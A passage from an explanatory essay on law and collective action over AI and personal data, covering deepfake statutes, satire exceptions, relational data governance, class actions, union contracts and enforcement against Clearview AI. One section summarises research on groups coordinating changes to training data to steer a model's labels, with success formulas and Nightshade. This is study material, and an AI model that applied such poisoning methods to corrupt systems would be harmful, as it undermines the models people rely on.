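All of these controls work best against an identifiable company or a public post. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can skip the identity check and keep the result private. According to Mondaq, the Danish draft's protection for performances did not cover making an imitation or using it privately. A ban on making imitations would be difficult to enforce without inspecting people's computers, and it would also apply to someone who recreated a dead parent's voice for comfort. But an imitation can do harm even if nobody posts it.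 If a fraudster uses a clone of the librarian to ask her sister for money, the call may end within minutes and leave no video for a platform to remove.

Takedown deadlines start only when someone complains. If a student posts a fake nude picture of a classmate on Friday evening, and the classmate finds and reports it on Sunday evening, the Take It Down Act gives the platform until Tuesday evening to remove it. The platform could therefore lawfully leave the picture up for four days. Others may have saved it by then and may post it on another site, where the victim would have to report it again.

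The poster may also be anonymous or abroad. Notices are more useful than lawsuits in such cases because a platform can remove a video without knowing who made it. But Denmark's culture ministry (Kulturministeriet) explained in 2025 that a platform might remove a video in Denmark while people in other countries could still see it. Someone whose customers or relatives live abroad would get only partial relief.

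A foreign company with American customers can be easier to sue than a foreign individual. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes a California lawsuit against the Ukrainian company behind Reface, a face-swapping app. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, complained that the company used his image to promote the app. In September 2023, the judge let the case proceed under the same state publicity law that Angwin cites.

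Likeness laws also don't cover most imitation of a person's opinions or writing style. If Grammarly had given its customers the same advice without naming Angwin, she would have had little basis for her claim, even if the model had based every suggestion on her work. If a model fine-tuned on a writer's books produced a novel, a publisher could sell it under an invented name without using the writer's name, face or voice. Copyright may not help either, because it protects particular expression and not a general style.

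The same gap applies to digital twins that stay inside an organization. An employer could use a copy of a coworker to answer routine questions, or a political campaign could use a twin of the librarian to predict how she would respond to a leaflet. Neither would necessarily publish anyone's likeness. A law that covered these uses would have to define when predicting what someone thinks becomes imitating them, and a broad definition could restrict ordinary guesses by managers, pollsters and friends.

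### Satire, news and free speech

People imitate others for many legitimate reasons. Impressionists mock politicians, filmmakers re-create historical events, and journalists show fakes to expose them. If every realistic imitation needed consent, politicians could block the ones that mock them. This is why the Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act have exceptions for satire and criticism.

Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the content is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected to this part of the earlier draft because Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation. Satirists who can't predict how a court will interpret the word may decide not to publish. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget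 (KUU) Alm. del* records a question to the minister that raised Justitia's objection and also asked whether the government had documented any case of deepfakes threatening Danish democracy.

Stampe has given examples of the harm she wants to prevent. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak, and others misused the image of another politician, Karsten Hønge, in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. Hønge's case supports the bill, because voters can't judge what a politician thinks if they keep seeing invented statements. Stampe's own case supports it less, because she says such a video is a violation even if it ends with the word "satire" or appears on a satirical page, and the exception may need to protect videos like that.

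Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it, but a platform will usually decide first. It risks a fine if it leaves an illegal video online after a complaint, but loses very little by removing a lawful joke. The 48-hour deadline in the Take It Down Act creates the same incentive to remove content, and the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A person could therefore report an embarrassing but genuine picture and get it removed before anyone examined the claim.

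Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the person who posted a video a quick way to appeal and by penalizing knowingly false complaints. But an appeal may put the video back online while someone reviews it, and a frightened victim may not complain if a mistake could lead to a penalty.

Narrower laws raise fewer of these problems. A fake nude picture of a private person adds almost nothing to public debate, so there is little reason to delay its removal. Laws on advertising leave most political speech alone, and California also allows a defense for work that significantly transforms a person's likeness. The company in the Reface case relied on this defense, but the judge did not accept it as a reason to end the lawsuit early. The Danish bill covers only realistic imitations, so a cartoonist could still draw Stampe saying anything.

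But narrow laws leave out much of what could happen to someone like the librarian. A fake recording of her insulting a reader is neither sexual nor an advertisement, and she could lose her job over it. If the recording contains a false claim of fact, she might be able to sue for defamation, which needs no special law about AI. A lawsuit would take much longer than a takedown notice, and she would first have to find out who made the recording.

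## Lawsuits, bargaining and public control of data

If the librarian won a lawsuit over a fake recording, the judgment would help only her, and it would not stop a company from inferring facts about her from strangers' data. People can also act as a group by suing together, bargaining through a union, changing their data in a coordinated way, or persuading lawmakers to pass rules that apply even when nobody complains.

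### Data as a relation between people

Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that data law focuses on the wrong relationship. Privacy rights and contracts govern what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the company that collects their data. They leave out the horizontal relation, between that person and everyone who resembles them in a way the company can use.

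Suppose Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping they will help identify other members. A company buys the site and trains tattoo-recognition software on the photographs, and the authorities later detain Ben because his tattoo matches. Adam agreed to share his pictures and approves of the result. Paying Adam or giving him more control would not help Ben, who never dealt with the company and has nothing to opt out of.

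Viljoen argues that the company wants Adam's photographs because they help it make predictions about people like Ben. She therefore rejects the idea that the effect on Ben is an unlucky side effect of Adam's deal with the company, like pollution that a factory owner would gladly be rid of. For the same reason, she doubts that stronger individual rights would remove the incentive to collect so much data.

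Viljoen would instead judge data collection by its purpose and by who has a say in it. Two hypothetical organizations, a company called Watercorp and a public authority called Waterorg, each record every household's water use. Watercorp sells what it learns to advertisers and insurers, while Waterorg uses the records to share out water fairly in a drought. A law that looked only at consent would treat the two alike. She would let Waterorg collect the data even from households that object, as long as the public has a real say in the purposes and conditions.

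Liberals can reply that collective decisions may override individual choices. Cate, a resident in Viljoen's example, objects to the data collection. Viljoen says that Cate's concern is really about how the authority uses everyone's records, since it can work out her habits from similar households anyway. But if the decision is collective, Cate is one person among thousands and may be outvoted. Majorities can be bad judges of who needs privacy, as the history of gay Americans that Piper mentions suggests. A collective decision can also override someone who wants to share, such as a patient with a rare disease who wants to give her records to a developer that her community has voted to exclude.

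Viljoen accepts that people keep a personal interest in their information even when data is under democratic control, and that institutions may owe special concern to some minority interests. This leaves open who makes the final decision, which could depend on the data. Neighbors' records may reveal roughly how much water Cate uses, but they can't show that she left home at 7:40 this morning, so refusing to share her own records protects that information. She could keep a veto over her own detailed records while the public decides whether insurers may use general patterns to set her premium.

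### Changing what a model learns

A group can sometimes influence a company without a new law. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members alter their data together to change what a model learns. For example, freelancers on a job platform might all add the same unusual mark to their résumés so that the platform's model learns to treat the mark as a sign of a particular skill.

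The company trains its model on a mixture of the group's data and everyone else's:

*P* = α*Q* + (1 − α)*P*₀

Here α is the group's share of the population, *P*₀ is the data as it would look without the group, and *Q* is the members' altered data. Each member adds the mark to their file and changes its label to the one the group wants. The group's success, *S*(α), is the probability that the trained model gives that label to a randomly chosen person's file once it carries the mark. Hardt and colleagues prove that:

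*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × (((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)) × ξ

ξ (xi) is the largest share of the original data that could already carry the mark. Δ (delta) is the most by which the wanted label trails the most likely label for marked files in the original data, and it can't exceed 1. ε measures how far the model falls short of the best one the data allows, and it must be below 0.5. It is unrelated to the ε used in differential privacy.

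Suppose the platform has 10,000 freelancers and 0.1% of their résumés already carry the mark, so ξ is 0.001. Take the least favorable Δ, which is 1, and a model that learns perfectly, so ε is 0. If 100 freelancers join, α is 0.01 and the guarantee is:

1 − 99 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.901

With 50 members it falls to 0.801. For one freelancer acting alone, the formula gives about −9, which guarantees nothing.

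To test this, the researchers trained a small language model to tag résumés with IT skills, using 25,000 résumés from a real freelancing platform. The mark was a rarely used dash, inserted every 20 words. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels, it controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 résumés, or under 0.5% of the data. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all résumés. Even then, it could not reliably make that skill the model's top prediction. The second result is more realistic for the many people who control what they write but not how a company labels it.

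The experiment also left out the hardest part, persuading people to participate, because the researchers altered the files themselves. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) identifies free-riding as a classic obstacle, since a freelancer may prefer to let others do the work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar approach for music recommendations, in which listeners reorder their playlists to promote songs. Changing one playlist has little effect, and the work does not develop an app for organizing participants, leaving that to future research. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to such groups, but a group would also have more people to organize on a larger platform.

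These results concern models that choose a label or recommend a song, not models that write text, such as chatbots. Nightshade, which corrupts what image generators learn, comes closer to testing generative AI, but later software detected nearly all of its altered pictures. Any mark that a group's members share could be detected too, because a company that learns of the mark can search for it and discard those files.

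Even a successful group has not opted out. Its members influence the model by supplying data, and the company can still use that data to rank them or draw conclusions about them. The closest Hardt and colleagues come to an opt-out is a strategy for making a model ignore one feature of people's data, such as a clue to their age. If the model learns perfectly and the group wants it to ignore the feature 90% of the time, a group of this size is enough:

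α = 2τ / (0.1 + 2τ)

Here τ (tau) is how much the feature changes the probabilities of the labels, on average. If τ is 0.01, the group needs about 17% of the population. If τ is 0.2, the formula gives 80%, though a smaller group might succeed in practice. The method needs the fewest people when the feature reveals little about the label, so it would be a poor defense for shoppers whose purchases strongly suggest a pregnancy.

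Members could stop supplying data altogether, which researchers call a data strike. But a company can often learn the same patterns from a small minority who keep supplying it, as the example of the large retailer showed.

### Who decides, and for whom

Most groups that want a say over data use older tools. The table compares four of them.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | What people have won |
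|---|---|---|---|
| US class action | Lead plaintiffs and their lawyers, with a judge's approval | The defendant and everyone in the class who doesn't opt out | $1.5 billion from Anthropic over pirated books |
| EU representative action | An approved consumer or privacy group, then a court | The defendant and, in claims for money, the people the group represents | Little against AI training so far |
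| Union contract | Union negotiators and voting members | Employers who sign and the workers they employ under it | Consent and pay rules for actors' digital replicas |
| Data trust or cooperative | Trustees or members | Contributors and organizations that agree to the terms | Shared control of some city and workplace data |

The Anthropic settlement is by far the largest of these gains, but it did not establish a right to keep one's work out of training. The authors' successful claim concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The money also went to people who held rights in the books, so the librarian would have received nothing for being described in a memoir.

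A class action binds people who may never hear of it, so they can lose their claims in a bad settlement. The facial recognition company Clearview AI negotiated a settlement with Americans whose photographs it had collected, but an appeals court threw it out, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. The judges said a representative of the nationwide class should have signaled agreement before the lower court approved such "meager" benefits for that class.

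In the EU, an approved organization can ask a court to stop a practice without identifying each person affected. A German consumer group tried this against Meta's AI training in 2025, but the Cologne court let the training continue. Claims for money are harder when each person has lost little. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* reports on a UK Supreme Court case about whether modest distress from a data breach deserves compensation. Lawyers say the case could make mass claims possible again. If a company causes ten million people £20 worth of distress each, hardly any will sue alone, but together their claims total £200 million.

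Unlike consumers, union members can exert pressure by stopping work. After a strike in 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract that requires film and television studios to get performers' consent for digital replicas and pay for their use. But the contract doesn't bind a stranger who clones an actor's voice at home. The librarian could benefit from this kind of bargaining only if her own union bargained with the library.

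Data trusts and cooperatives let people manage data together. Viljoen describes South African fishing cooperatives that use a shared platform to track where their catch is sold, and a civic trust in Barcelona that manages the city's data. These projects give people useful information, but that information doesn't by itself stop an AI developer. Private trusts usually pool their members' individual rights, so they would represent Adam but not Ben. In Europe, they also face a legal objection. Many commentators thought the proposed Data Governance Act would violate fundamental rights by letting people hand over control that the law says they can't give away.

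### Who owns a worker's AI copy

Chinese workers are already arguing with employers about digital copies of workers, mostly without a contract that settles the matter. At a gaming media company in Shandong, staff can send questions to an AI copy of a colleague who has resigned. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) reports that the former colleague agreed to this. The copy answers routine questions, prepares presentations and sends calendar invitations, though someone at the company said it was not as smart as he was. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites reports that other firms have used former employees' chats and documents to train AI systems that continue their work.

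Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Hou, distinguishes between work data, which a company may own, and the abilities a person builds up over years. The distinction is hard to apply because one document can contain both. If the librarian writes to a colleague about how to calm an angry reader, the message is part of the library's records, but it also contains judgment she may have acquired long before she worked there. Qian and Yu point out that data protection law covers personal data and intellectual property law covers authored works, but this kind of know-how fits neither category.

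Chen Tianhao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks that companies and employees should settle ownership in their contracts. But an employee who needs the job may have to accept whatever the contract says, and one who has already left has little to bargain with. Qian and Yu therefore want unions to negotiate over how employers use these copies and share the benefits, and governments to set the broader rules. Colleagues may also blame the original worker for the copy's bad advice, which the worker usually has no way to correct.

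### Rules that apply without a request

A public rule can protect people who have no union, don't know about any relevant lawsuit and have never filled in an opt-out form. Lawmakers can ban specific uses of data, such as predicting pregnancy for advertising, regardless of who supplied the data. They can also limit data collection, which leaves fewer copies for training later models.

An opt-in default protects people who miss a notice, as many of the Meta users in noyb's survey did. Audits, like those California will require of data brokers, can check whether companies obey any of these rules.

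The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted" scraping, which means gathering faces from the internet or security cameras without looking for anyone in particular. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of a tool that takes faces from social media sites to build a database of several billion images. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban has no exception for the police, and that posting pictures on social media does not count as consent to being in such a database. The ban covers the librarian's three staff photographs even if she has never objected.

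Even under the ban, a company may be able to look for pictures of particular people, scrape voices, or collect faces to train a model that draws fictitious people, though other laws may apply. The ban also doesn't seem to stop police from using databases scraped before it took effect. The Future of Privacy Forum treats it as an open question whether European police may use a database built abroad.

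### Enforcement against Clearview AI

Clearview, the company that Fawkes was designed to defeat, shows how hard such a rule may be to enforce. Regulators had already acted against it under the GDPR. According to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, the group and others complained about the company in five jurisdictions in 2021, and regulators in all five found its behavior illegal. The people whose faces were in the database did not have to take part.

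Italy fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022 and ordered it to erase data on people in the country. France fined it another €20 million that October, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in September 2024. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) cites noyb as saying that the company has not paid its fines and has no establishment in the EU. A regulator can't easily seize money or inspect servers in another country.

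noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. Austrian law allows criminal penalties for some data protection violations, and CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that Clearview's managers could face prison. A manager who wants to visit Europe might take that more seriously than a fine on the company. But the prosecutors would have to take up the case first.

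Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction to impose the fine. In October 2025, a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision, and Clearview appealed again. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three-day hearing that began on October 19, 2026.

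The case depends partly on whether Clearview's business counts as monitoring people's behavior, because UK data protection law applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the UK. Clearview denies that it does, and also argues that the law doesn't cover its work for foreign governments. Privacy International replies that only the governments themselves can claim that protection. If Clearview won the second argument, a company could avoid the law by selling only to foreign police, even though the people in its database would be just as exposed.

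Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. A photograph doesn't reliably show where someone lives, so the company might be unable to remove British residents without removing many other people. Clearview may have good reason to fear the order, but that does little to justify leaving the people in its database without protection.

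Clearview also has customers beyond the reach of European regulators. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that US immigration authorities were paying for its service. The AI Act's ban should be more effective against companies that have offices and sales in Europe to lose.

### How collective control can fail

Countries could close some cross-border gaps by enforcing one another's fines. But collective control can also fail within a single city, since a company that writes a data trust's rules can keep much of its power while appearing to give it up. Sidewalk Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned a Toronto neighborhood that would collect data about city life. When residents protested, it proposed a civic trust to manage the data. Viljoen writes that the plan bundled permission to collect data with permission to use it, and increased private control over the more sensitive information.

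A government can also misuse data it collected for a good reason. Waterorg's records would show which houses have more residents than are officially registered, and a later government might want them for immigration raids. Viljoen points to census offices and libraries as better examples, because they have strict limits on what they may do with people's information. Such limits protect people only as long as lawmakers keep them and officials obey them.

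Groups can also work against one another. Freelancers who want a model to reward experience may change their data while newcomers change theirs to make it reward low prices. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. An elected body can hear both sides before it decides, but its decision still binds the side that loses.

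Strict rules can deprive the public of useful knowledge. Viljoen warns that a public project may collect too little data if participation is voluntary, and that in a drought the poorest and driest districts would suffer most from bad planning. Health authorities similarly hoped that 60% of people would use COVID-19 tracing apps, although the apps were of some use below that level. A rule could let researchers use sensitive data under supervision and forbid companies to use it for advertising, but someone would have to decide which projects count as research.

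Compliance also costs small developers proportionally more. A $200,000 annual audit would take a tenth of a company's revenue if it earns $2 million, but a negligible share if it earns $100 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small companies or pay for their audits. An exemption would be risky where the harm doesn't depend on a company's size, because even a small firm can scrape billions of faces.
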